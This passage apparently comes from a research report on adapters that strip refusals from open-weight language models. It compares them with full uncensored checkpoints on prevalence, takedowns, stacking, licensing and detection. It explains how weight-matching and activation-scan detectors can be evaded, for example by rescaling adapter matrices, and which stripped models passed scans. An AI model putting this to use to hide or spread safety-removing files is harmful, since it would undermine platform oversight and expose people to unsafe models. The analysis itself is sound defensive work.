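If the conclusion is right, the module is at a disadvantage because it takes more work to set up. A developer who wants a program that installs with one command would do better to merge the module into the base model, compress the result and distribute that. Some users never handle a model file. For example, 110 of the projects mention Telegram, where a project can offer an uncensored model as an ordinary chat contact.

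### How many people publish adapters

10a Labs doesn't count adapters separately from full checkpoints. Either can count as an original, so the study can't show how common each form is. For 21 per cent of the originals, the published information doesn't indicate which technique the maker used.

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 text models from Hugging Face, with data up to July 2025, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. Testing every model would have taken too long, so they linked each one to the models and training data it came from. They then trained a classifier to judge whether a model was uncensored, based partly on those links.

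Two reviewers read the models' descriptions to find out how people had made each model. Compression accounted for 74.5 per cent of the models. Another 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, and the rest were mostly blends or direct edits of the weights. The descriptions of 523 of the trained or fine-tuned models, or 4.5 per cent of all the uncensored models, mention parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the group of methods that includes adapters.

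However, this share counts models trained with such methods, including any whose creators merged the adapter into the base model and uploaded only the full checkpoint. There could also be adapters among the 1,058 fine-tuned models with no stated method and the 230 other models that the reviewers couldn't classify at all. If all of these and the 523 were adapters, they would make up about 16 per cent of the collection. The real share is probably much lower, although the search may have missed some adapters.

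Adapters are common on Hugging Face as a whole. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that the site hosts hundreds of thousands of them. The site had more than two million models in 2025, which suggests that roughly a tenth were adapters. The paper counts 958 adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, the base with the most adapters, after excluding those with missing licences, unusual designs or faulty files.

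Downloads show a similar pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's download records to examine how the most popular models, which together account for about half of all downloads, were trained. In 2025, models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning received 8.8 per cent of these downloads, up from 0.7 per cent in 2022 and earlier. Quantised models received 12.2 per cent.

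These figures cover every kind of model, including image generators, for which people have made thousands of adapters that reproduce artistic styles. Yet in the image service studied in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), only about 22 per cent of requests used an adapter.

None of this directly measures what users of uncensored models would choose if adapters and full models were equally available. Adapters may be rare among uncensored models because few publishers offer them. But publishers respond to demand, and 10a Labs found that some take requests for compressed copies, so more safety-stripping modules would probably exist if many people wanted them.

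### What the model and download counts include

Published totals for uncensored models differ partly because they count different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), another survey, searched Hugging Face for terms that suggest a model lacks safeguards. Two press reports give later figures, including one from the developer of the automated stripping tool.

| Source | Data up to | What the figure covers | Models | Downloads |
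|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models and copies, including ordinary models that never had safeguards | 11,598 | about 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Uploads with matching keywords, including copies | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, then compressed copies | 3,471 and 8,164 | not given |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models stripped with one technique | over 6,000 | not given |
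| The Irish Times | May 2026 | The tool author's own claim for his tool | over 3,500 | 13 million |

The figure of 179 million downloads is the average per model in Lin and colleagues' study multiplied by the number of models. Ten models account for nearly half of the total. The most popular, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary release from the French company Mistral that came without safeguards. The total therefore greatly overstates demand for models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed.

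Sokhansanj's count of 43.1 million downloads is a better guide, though the search terms included "roleplay" and could have caught models whose makers weren't trying to remove refusals. The total was also only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular Qwen model.

The tool author's claim works out to about 3,700 downloads per model. This is plausible given Sokhansanj's average of about 5,500, but nobody seems to have checked the claim. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because someone who rents a new server each week may download the same model every time.

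Sokhansanj also found that quantised models made up 47.5 per cent of uploads but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. This seems to contradict 10a Labs' view that compressed copies are what people actually deploy, but the 10.1 per cent is probably too low. The account that 10a Labs lists as the largest maker of compressed copies received 21.5 per cent of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Sokhansanj treated models without a clear sign of quantisation as uncompressed, which may have misclassified many of this account's files. The figures also leave out downloads from other registries.

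The two sources disagree about compression, but in both, most of the models are complete. The most common upload in Sokhansanj's data has about 8 billion parameters and takes up 15.8 GB, small enough to fit on a good home graphics card.

### Taking down a full checkpoint

If Hugging Face deletes the original upload of an uncensored checkpoint, an average of 2.4 compressed copies remain, usually in other people's accounts.

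After deleting a model, the platform still has to find its copies. Hugging Face lets uploaders record which model theirs came from and whether their version is a fine-tune, a quantised copy, an adapter or a blend. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models. A moderator could follow the same links from a deleted original to its copies, if the uploaders had recorded them. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original base model for 6.3 per cent of the uploads in its study, most of them copies of models with custom names.

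Software can find many of the others. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a search for words such as "uncensored" found 74 per cent of known uncensored models, and their classifier found 99 per cent. They chose most of the test models because their descriptions called them uncensored, so the classifier would probably do worse when publishers hide what they are uploading.

Matching the files themselves is harder. A platform can compute a short fingerprint of each file and block any upload that matches it, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and compression changes nearly all the numbers. One checkpoint can exist in several compressed formats, each at several levels of precision, so the platform would have to block each version separately or compare the weights approximately.

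Someone can also re-upload the checkpoint from a new account or post it on another site. Lin and colleagues found 33 per cent of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms. Many smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to attract users, so a model can spread without its maker doing anything. Hugging Face can't delete those copies, or the ones on people's own computers.

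A few accounts make most of the copies, so a platform could remove many at once. Deleting the three largest accounts would remove 4,205 compressed copies. But 3,959 copies would remain, more than one for each original, along with nearly all the originals.

One of the three accounts, along with its 936 compressed copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says the models survive as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many, or whether the platform or the owner removed the account. The disappearance is therefore weak evidence about how well a takedown works.

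### Taking down a module

The module goes through the same steps as a full model. Deleting the original upload is just as easy, and the uploader may have recorded which base model it belongs to. Laufer and colleagues found that people rarely build further models on adapters or quantised copies, so a module's family tree will usually be short. But if anyone has merged the module into its base, deleting the module doesn't remove the merged checkpoint or any compressed copies of it.

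The module's file is also easy to alter to avoid a match. In the example from the first section, B was the column (1, 2) and A was the row (1, −1). Doubling B and halving A gives (2, 4) and (0.5, −0.5). This changes every number in the file but leaves BA, and therefore the module's effect, the same. A platform can catch this by comparing the products BA instead of the files, which takes far less computing than comparing whole checkpoints.

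The module's clearest advantage over a full model is that it can be re-uploaded in seconds or minutes instead of hours. People can also share such a small file privately, on a memory stick or in a chat group, where hosting platforms wouldn't detect it, which would make the module especially hard to eliminate.

The module needs its base model, but this does little to help the platform because the base is a legitimate release that will normally stay online. The dependence matters more when the module loses its description. Many of the public adapters that Aharon and colleagues checked loaded on the wrong base, so a user might have to try several versions to find the right one. A complete checkpoint avoids this problem because it already contains the matching weights.

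Laufer and colleagues found that when people adapt and re-share a model, the new version's documentation is on average about half as long as the parent model's. Someone who re-uploads a module under a vague name to avoid deletion also makes it harder for strangers to use.

### How much extra persistence matters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given copy of a file, and that finding one copy doesn't help it find another. If n copies exist, the chance that at least one survives is

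1 − 0.9ⁿ

An average checkpoint, with its original and two copies, has a 27 per cent chance of surviving. A popular one with ten copies has a 65 per cent chance. If the module's small size led people to make 30 copies, it would have a 96 per cent chance.

The module is clearly harder to eliminate in this example, but someone who wants a model without refusals needs only one that works. If five equally good checkpoints of the same base each have ten copies, the chance that at least one of the five survives is about 99.5 per cent. Adding the module raises this to 99.98 per cent, which makes almost no practical difference.

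The module would matter more if only one uncensored checkpoint existed, with few copies. If there were three copies of that checkpoint, the chance that some uncensored version survives would rise from 27 to 97 per cent with the addition of 30 copies of the module. This situation is more likely with a very large model than with the small ones most people use.

Deleting an uncensored model from a platform also doesn't stop people from remaking it. The developer of the automated stripping tool told NPR, in the story carried by WXXI News, that he is working to keep the tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face remove the models it produces.

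Takedowns can still deter casual users, and they probably work better against the module than against a checkpoint, because someone who has lost the module's instructions has more to work out than someone with a complete model.

### Platform rules

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits the uncensored models they studied, but in 2025 its moderators relied on user reports to find them. Only 16.5 per cent of the models carried a warning that they were not suitable for all audiences, and a warning leaves the file available. Lin and colleagues recommend that platforms check uploads proactively. When they shared their findings, two smaller hosting platforms promised to improve their services.

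Where removal relies on reports, a module may be slightly more likely than a full model to stay online. A file with few downloads attracts few complaints, and someone who tries an adapter on the wrong base model may never discover what it does. Once someone reports the module, though, the platform can delete it just as it can a full checkpoint.

GitHub told the Financial Times, in the article carried by The Irish Times, that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It says it allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers. These rules depend on the content's purpose, not on whether it is a small file or a complete model.

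When a developer restricts access to a base model, a full uncensored checkpoint lets people get the weights without meeting the developer's requirements. Longpre and colleagues note that many major models, including Meta's Llama series, require users to accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading. Someone with only the module must still meet these requirements or find an unofficial copy of the base model, though accepting conditions is not much of an obstacle.

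### Licences and laws

A developer may also object that a publisher has broken the base model's licence. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the agreement. But Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of fine-tuned models list a different licence from their parent's, usually a more permissive one. When a modified Gemma model lists a different licence, it is most often one without such restrictions.

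A licensing complaint is easier to make against a full checkpoint because it contains a modified copy of the developer's weights. The module contains only the low-rank matrices B and A, which its maker trained separately, so its publisher could argue that it includes no part of the original model. The outcome might depend on how the licence defines a derivative.

Many people ignore licences in either case. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services running on 98 uncensored models. The licences of 25 of those models prohibited commercial use, but 25 of the services used them commercially.

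Laws that place duties on a model's developer, such as the EU's AI Act, also raise the question of when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. A rule based on computing power would treat a module and its merged checkpoint alike, because both come from the same training. A rule limited to modifications that used a large fraction of the original training's computing power would cover neither, since stripping a model often costs only a few dollars.

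A rule based on what the finished model can do would also treat the module and the full uncensored model alike, as long as regulators tested the module attached to its base. But if a law covered only the distribution of complete models, someone could avoid it by publishing the module alone and leaving users to download the base. Legislators could close this gap by defining a model to include any file whose main purpose is to change how another model behaves. That definition would also cover the many harmless adapters for artistic styles and medical vocabulary, so the legal duties would have to depend on what the file does to the model.

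## Combining the module with other adapters

Even if the module works on only one base model, its owner could load it alongside a specialist adapter, such as one for chemistry or programming. The combined model might perform better in that field and no longer refuse requests. Because each adapter can be paired with many others, a small collection allows many variants. But a full uncensored checkpoint allows nearly the same variants, and adapters often work less well together than alone.

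### The arithmetic of stacking

When a user stacks adapters, the software adds all their updates to the same base weights. Each adapter can have its own strength, a number that multiplies its update. For two adapters the output is

h = Wx + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths. A strength of 1 applies an update in full, 0.5 applies half of it, and 0 switches it off. Each further adapter adds another term. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, describe this weighted sum as a common way to combine adapters.

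Updates to the same matrix can cancel or reinforce each other. In the example from the first section, the base model turned the input (3, 1) into (6, 3), and the adapter's correction of (2, 4) made it (8, 7). Here that adapter is the module, and a second adapter, for chemistry, has the column (1, −2) as its B and the row (0, 2) as its A. The chemistry adapter's correction for the same input is (2, −4), so the output with both adapters is (10, 3). The chemistry adapter cancels the module's change to the second number and doubles its change to the first. At half strength, the chemistry adapter's correction is (1, −2) and the output is (9, 5), which restores half of the module's change to the second number.

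Adapters can also interfere with each other when they change different matrices, because the module's changes in one layer alter the chemistry adapter's inputs in later layers.

### A hundred pairings from 25 files

With 5 stripping modules and 20 specialist adapters for the same base model, a user can make 100 pairings from 25 files. Merging each pairing into the base would produce 100 full checkpoints. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and rank-16 adapters, the base and the 25 files take up about 0.15 TB, compared with about 14 TB for the 100 checkpoints.

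This comparison makes the module look more useful than it is, because a specialist adapter can also attach to a full uncensored checkpoint. Five such checkpoints and 20 specialist adapters give the same 100 pairings, also from 25 files, and take up about 0.71 TB. Most of the saving therefore comes from keeping the specialist adapters separate, and much less from keeping the refusal-suppressing part separate.

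The five modules all do the same job, so most users would pick the best one and have 20 useful pairings instead of 100. The base model with one module and 20 specialist adapters takes up 149.8 GB, compared with 149.4 GB for one uncensored checkpoint with the same adapters.

If the uncensored checkpoint was made by merging the module into the original model at full strength, adding a specialist adapter to it produces the same model, apart from rounding, as adding the module and the adapter to the original. A checkpoint made with another technique may work better or worse with the adapter.

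Users can also combine full checkpoints with each other. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged complete fine-tuned models by calculating how each differed from their shared base and adding the differences together. This takes more storage and computing than stacking small adapter files, but it lets users mix changes from several makers without adapters.

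A separate module is still more convenient in one way, because the user can turn its strength down if it spoils the specialist adapter's answers. This would mostly help someone who already has the base model and several specialist adapters installed.

### How well adapters work together

The 100 pairings are also only combinations that load. Studies of ordinary adapters suggest that many of them would disappoint.

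Aharon and colleagues combined four public adapters, for mathematics, coding, general language tasks and medicine, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. They first checked that each adapter matched the model and changed it more than trivially. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Adapters | School maths | Competition maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 15.4 | 62.8 |
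| All four at full strength | 60.3 | 14.2 | 44.5 |
| All four at half strength | 70.5 | 17.0 | 56.1 |

At full strength, the combination was clearly worse than the plain model at school maths and coding. Halving the strengths restored the school maths score and recovered most of the loss in coding. The gain in competition maths is too small to distinguish from chance.

Interference between the adapters may explain little of the loss in school maths. Loaded alone, the general language adapter lowered the score by 5.3 points, the maths adapter by 4.7 and the coding adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, about the same as the loss with all four loaded.

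Aharon and colleagues also tested a pair of adapters, which is closer to combining a module with one specialist adapter. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 49.8 per cent on school maths without adapters, 52.7 with a maths adapter and 36.5 with a general language adapter. With both, it scored 44.7 at full strength and 49.2 at half strength, so the benefit of the maths adapter disappeared in each case. A chemistry adapter might also lose its benefit when combined with a module that makes the model's answers worse.

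One unsuitable adapter, such as the Llama 3 adapter that Aharon and colleagues merged into Llama 3.1, can ruin a whole stack. When they tested it alone on ten short prompts, its effect on the model's predictions looked no more unusual than a matching adapter's. A user who tries a few questions could easily miss the problem.

Merging larger groups of adapters works less well. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight adapters for a Mistral model. In about two-thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent from the level reached with that task's own adapter. Only one group kept every task's score within 10 per cent of that level.

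The choice of tasks mattered much more than the merging method. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent, while accuracy at identifying what pronouns refer to fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. Combining the module with one specialist adapter should cause fewer conflicts than merging eight models, but a pairing may fail even if a similar one worked.

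*LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It reports stable results, with little sign of destructive interference, from a method that selects 20 adapters to suit each input before merging them. Careful selection may avoid some of the problems that occur with random groups.

### Why combinations fail

Overlap between the updates is a possible but unproven cause of failures like the one in the chemistry adapter example. Adapters overlap more than chance would predict. *LILAC* (2026) measured overlap between adapters for an image model, each trained separately to depict a particular person. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the maximum), the average pair scored 0.106, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size.

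But removing the overlap between adapters doesn't necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 image adapters, each on a different subject, and combined them in every possible pair. They compared plain addition with a method that randomly drops parts of each update so that the two can't overlap. Five viewers preferred plain addition in 81 per cent of comparisons, partly because dropping parts of an update lowers image quality. When Zhang and colleagues dropped parts at random without preventing overlap, viewers liked the results almost as much as those with no overlap, so overlap seems to have made little difference.

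Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language models. Incompatibility between the fine-tuned models' internal representations of the same text predicted merge failures better than measures of conflict between their weight changes, which barely predicted them. A user therefore can't rely on comparing two adapter files to see whether they will work together, and has to test the combined model.

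*Position* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for another limit, which applies to adapters that each teach a model one relation between facts. For example, if one adapter teaches who people's mothers are and another teaches where people were born, adding them doesn't reliably produce a model that can say where someone's mother was born. This limit matters less for the module, which contributes no facts, than for someone who hopes to build up expertise by stacking several specialist adapters.

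### The value of a large collection

Combining many public adapters also helps less than training one for the task. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* describes tests of 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 on 62 tasks. The model's mean score was 46.7 per cent without adapters and 49.6 per cent with 30 randomly chosen adapters averaged together. A single new adapter trained on 100 examples of the task reached 65.7 per cent.

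When the researchers averaged this new adapter with the public ones, accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent, because averaging gives each adapter only a small share of its normal strength. Tuning the strengths on the 100 examples raised accuracy to 67.5 per cent. Replacing the public adapters with random numbers gave 67.2 per cent, so the public adapters had contributed almost nothing specific to the task.

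Merging complete models gave similarly small gains. Hitit and colleagues used six methods to merge up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only simple addition reliably beat the base model, generally by less than one percentage point.

These studies measured ordinary skills, and a module might combine better because suppressing refusals is a simpler change than teaching a subject. Even so, a person who wants help in one field needs a good adapter for that field, and 19 adapters for other fields can't replace it. The person may also have to adjust the adapters' strengths, and trying three for each adapter turns 100 pairings into 900 combinations, which would take far more effort to test than to store.

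### Specialist training that weakens refusals

A specialist adapter may make the module partly unnecessary, because Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless training data can weaken refusals applies to specialist training too. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned for a particular field often refuse substantially fewer harmful requests than before. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the same problem after training on data without harmful content or examples of refusals.

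Adapter training can weaken a model's safeguards even when its subject isn't sensitive. In the *RefusalGuard* (2026) experiments, ordinary adapter training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safeguards of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful material did.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, tested specialist adapters on models that had already had refusal training. Across eight professional fields, the models complied with an average of 54 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers don't appear to have run the same test on those models without adapters, but unmodified models usually comply far less. For instance, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, measured rates below 3 per cent for two small chat models on a different set of harmful requests. Specialist training therefore probably accounts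 for much of the 54 per cent.

Arazzi and colleagues' main experiment used seven models that had never had refusal training. With ordinary specialist adapters, these models complied with 69.8 per cent of harmful requests. When the adapters' training data also included safety examples, they complied with 1.4 per cent. The gap shows how much an adapter's maker can reduce harmful compliance by including safety examples. Because the models had no refusal training, the experiment doesn't show how much specialist training weakens existing refusals.

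The loss of refusals isn't certain either. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that the effect of harmless fine-tuning varied with the data and the training settings. They added unsafe examples to study the problem under controlled conditions. A person who downloads a specialist adapter can't tell without testing whether the model will still refuse.

The module adds least when a specialist adapter has already removed most of the refusals in its field. If the model with the adapter complies with only about half of requests, the module could still raise compliance considerably. If the adapter's training data included safety examples, the module may work less well than usual, because it was designed to suppress the base model's refusals, not any that the adapter adds.

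Stacking would be most worrying on a model whose developer had filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data, because one adapter could supply the missing knowledge while the module suppressed the refusals. But someone able to train the knowledge adapter would have little need for the module, since training a model to answer questions about a dangerous subject is likely to weaken its refusals on that subject. The module would matter more if the knowledge adapter came from a legitimate laboratory that had taken care to preserve refusals. Even then, a user could attach that adapter to a full uncensored checkpoint instead.

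In March 2026, researchers reported that adapters that appear harmless on their own can weaken a model's safeguards when combined, so anyone who checks adapters for safety needs to test combinations as well as individual files.

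## Whether a separable module is easier to inspect and remove

Keeping the safety-stripping module separate could also help defenders, because an inspector can examine a small file on its own and an operator can remove it to restore the original model. These advantages would offset some of the danger from easy copying and sharing if they were large enough. In practice, they mostly help people who never wanted an uncensored model, and an inspector can often learn as much from a full uncensored checkpoint.

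### What an adapter file shows

The matrices B and A hold the entire difference between the base model and the modified one. An inspector can multiply them to see which of the model's matrices change, by how much and in which directions, without running the model or downloading the base. For the rank-16 adapter on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the inspector reads 0.41 GB instead of 141 GB.

A separate file also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. An operator can compare a fingerprint of the base model's file with that of the official release. If the two match, the base is genuine, and the adapter is the most likely cause of any change in behaviour. A full uncensored checkpoint would fail the same comparison, but so would a legitimate quantised or converted copy, as Messenger (2026) notes in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*.

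An operator can compare answers with and without the adapter while keeping only one copy of the base model in memory. To compare a full checkpoint with the official release, the operator has to load two complete models, together or one after the other.

However, the numbers in an adapter don't show what it does. In the earlier example, BA had the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), and those four numbers could belong to an adapter that suppresses refusals or to one that teaches chemistry. One adapter can also do both. A medical adapter could improve the model's medical answers and remove its refusals, and its file would contain a single set of changes, not a separate set for each effect.

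### Recovering the change from a full checkpoint

If a full checkpoint C came from merging a module into a known base W, subtraction recovers the change:

C − W = (W + BA) − W = BA

In the example, the merged matrix had the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), and the base had (2, 0) and (0, 3). Subtracting the base from the merged matrix gives the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), which is exactly BA. With real 16-bit weights, rounding makes the result slightly inexact. The inspector also needs both complete files, which is a burden for a platform that checks thousands of uploads but not for someone who checks one.

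The separate file is therefore more useful to an inspector when subtraction works badly, which can happen for several reasons.

- The inspector may not know which base to subtract, as with some of the uploads that 10a Labs studied. An adapter still shows the change in that case, although nobody can test its behaviour without the right base.
- The checkpoint may contain several changes. Suppose that medical training had first changed the example matrix by (0, 2) and (1, 0), and that someone then merged in the module. Subtracting the base gives (1, 1) and (3, −2), and the inspector can't tell which part came from which step. If the medical model is also public, subtracting that model instead of the base isolates the module.
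- Quantisation may have hidden the change. Take a weight of 1.1 that the module raises to 1.2, in a format that can store only multiples of 0.5. The stored value is 1.0. Subtracting the original gives −0.1, the opposite of the real change. Some of the pattern may survive across millions of weights, but the inspector can no longer read it off exactly.

Even a clean subtraction doesn't show how the model will behave. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 20 fine-tuned models with the official releases they came from. In one middle layer of each model, they measured how far a weight matrix had moved and how much the model's internal response to harmful requests had changed direction. The change in direction was only weakly related to the drop in the models' safety and ability scores. Some models became clearly worse even though their direction barely changed.

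### Predicting harm from an adapter's numbers

A classifier might find patterns that a person can't see. Paul (2026) tested this in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, using 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model. Ten were harmless adapters trained on good answers, eight were trained to favour harmful answers, and six were trained to favour unhelpful ones. Another ten were calculated directly instead of trained, and four were left over from an earlier trial.

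For each layer, Paul multiplied the adapter's matrices B and A and summarised the product by its size, shape (whether a few directions account for most of the change) and alignment with an average harmless adapter. This can be done without running the model, but it requires the adapter file and a set of harmless adapters for the same base model.

The classifier learned from 23 adapters and made no mistakes on another 11. With so few test adapters, a classifier that was wrong 24 per cent of the time would still make no mistakes about once in 20 tries. The harmless adapters also came from a different training method than the harmful ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the method. A fairer test used only the adapters that favoured harmful or unhelpful answers, which all had the same training settings. The classifier separated these perfectly too, but the test included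 only five adapters.

Paul then measured behaviour on 330 harmful requests. The harmless adapters complied with 11.2 per cent on average, and the ones trained to favour harmful answers with 26.6 per cent. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's suspicion score and the compliance rate had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of this correlation came from the gap between the harmless adapters and the rest. The adapters that favoured unhelpful answers had equally high suspicion scores but complied with only 15.3 per cent of harmful requests. The classifier apparently detects unusual adapters more reliably than dangerous ones.

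Paul also tried the classifier on directly calculated adapters, a kind it had not been trained on. It rated all of them safer than every adapter trained to favour harmful or unhelpful answers, so a platform that relied on it would have accepted them all. This shows that a perfect score on adapters made by one method doesn't guarantee good results on those made by another. But the directly calculated adapters were broken and made the model produce repetitive gibberish, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would do on a working module made by an unfamiliar method.

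The study also tested no safety-stripping modules from public sites. Paul made all the adapters for the experiment, on one small model, and they changed only two of the seven kinds of matrix in each layer. Techniques for removing refusals can change the others.

A platform would also need far higher accuracy than an experiment with 11 test files can demonstrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site hosts 300,000 adapters, including 500 safety-stripping modules, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of each kind. It would catch 475 modules and wrongly flag 14,975 harmless adapters, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged files would be modules. The platform could still use the classifier to choose which files to test by running them.

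### Detecting altered safety training in a running model

Messenger's method works on complete models, with or without the original weights. It examines activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next while a model processes text. A model with refusal training usually represents harmful and harmless requests quite differently, and many ways of removing that training reduce the difference.

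The method gives the model 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as one about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. It places their activations along a line between the average harmless prompt and the average harmful one, then calculates

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ typical spread within each group

If the harmful prompts average 10, the harmless ones average 2 and the typical spread is 2, the separation is 4. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that the model has no working safety training. Two more sets of prompts test related concepts. The full scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

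Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and also measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests.

| Models | Separation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six official chat models | 4.55 to 8.37 | 5 to 57% |
| Official Mistral 7B chat model | 1.39 | 95% |
| Two Llama models without chat training | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% |
| Two Llama models retrained on data without refusals | 1.32 and 1.38 | 95% and 82% |
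| Llama 3.1 8B with refusals edited out | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B with refusals edited out | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45 | 97% |

The last two models passed, although they complied with nearly everything. The fine-tuned Llama scored higher than five of the seven official models, and measuring it at other layers didn't expose it. The method therefore flagged only three of the five deliberately uncensored models.

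Messenger reports an accuracy of 71 per cent, or 10 of the 14, after recalculating the pass marks for each model from the other 13. Two of the four errors are debatable. The method flagged the official Mistral model, which did comply with almost everything, and it rated the edited Llama as worse than its assigned category. The other two errors are the uncensored models that passed.

The scores are also imprecise. Of the 42 measurements (three concepts in each of 14 models), 26 had a margin of uncertainty that crossed the pass mark, so a different choice of prompts could have changed many of the pass-or-fail results.

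A second check compares the direction of the line with a stored record of the official model. The record takes up only about 50 KB, but using it requires knowing which model the checkpoint is supposed to be. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation changes by more than 20 per cent. The edited Llama failed clearly, with a similarity of 0.55. Messenger also counts the edited Gemma as caught, because its similarity fell below 0.8 at most layers. However, its average similarity of 0.83 and its change in separation of about 15 per cent are within the limits. Messenger concedes that neither check catches the fine-tuned Llama.

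Messenger had no independent set of models to test the method on, so its success rate on unfamiliar techniques is unknown. The two models that passed the first check are a bad sign, because each came from a technique that left the separation largely intact. A publisher could also run the scanner on several stripped versions and release one that passes.

Scanning activations has an advantage over subtraction for compressed checkpoints. In earlier tests, 4-bit quantisation changed an official Llama model's scores by at most 4.4 per cent and left a stripped model's score at 1.32. An inspector could run the same scan on a base model with a module attached, so this method gives little reason to prefer either a separable module or a full model.

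Neither study supports trusting a file just because it passed an automatic scan. Asking the model harmful questions is slower than scanning but catches the fine-tuned Llama immediately. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adapter can pass a check on the full-precision base model and behave differently on a quantised one. The operator should therefore test the configuration that will run, including any combination of adapters.

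### Unloading a bad adapter

Suppose a company downloads what it believes is a medical adapter and finds that its chatbot has stopped refusing harmful requests. If the adapter is still separate from the base model, the company can unload it and immediately restore the original model, including its refusals.

A company that made the same mistake with a full checkpoint has to replace the whole model with the official release. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the download takes about 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, and a company that kept a copy can skip it. The company may also have to quantise the official version again and test any other adapters it uses, which could take much longer. Still, the work takes only hours or days, and the company ends up with the same safe model.

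Once the module is merged into the base model, it is no longer much easier to inspect or remove than a full uncensored model. Because of rounding, subtracting the module's update BA may not restore the base weights exactly, so the company would do better to reload the official weights.

In either case, the company has to notice the problem first. A missing refusal produces no error message, and ordinary customers may never ask a question the model should refuse. Unloading the adapter also can't take back answers the chatbot has already given.

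The company may not want to give up the medical knowledge. Arazzi and colleagues built a program that changes the weights of an unsafe specialist adapter so that the model refuses harmful requests while keeping most of its expertise. Across seven base models, it cut the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from about 70 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on specialist questions fell by 3.7 percentage points. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public site. The person repairing the adapter needs no training data, but somebody has to train a separate version of the program for each base model.

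This is a benefit of separate files, because the program takes an adapter's B and A matrices as input and can't work directly on a full checkpoint. It matters less for a file that only suppresses refusals, since a company can unload that file. The seven base models had no refusal training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program could repair an adapter that suppresses existing refusals. Arazzi and colleagues make no claim about publishers who design an adapter to resist the repair.

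When a user wants the module, whether anyone else can remove it depends on where it runs. On a shared server, the provider can unload one customer's module without interrupting others who use the same base model. The provider can also shut down a full uncensored checkpoint, but the customer can move either one to another machine. On a private computer, only the owner can unload the module, and the owner has no reason to.

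Easy removal therefore reduces harm from accidents but not from deliberate misuse. An extra user, someone for whom m ≤ w < c, has chosen the module because it removes refusals. Being able to detach it doesn't change m, w or c, so the number of extra users stays the same.

### Small files that strengthen refusals

Adapters can also make a model refuse more. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained such adapters using only harmful requests paired with safe responses, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

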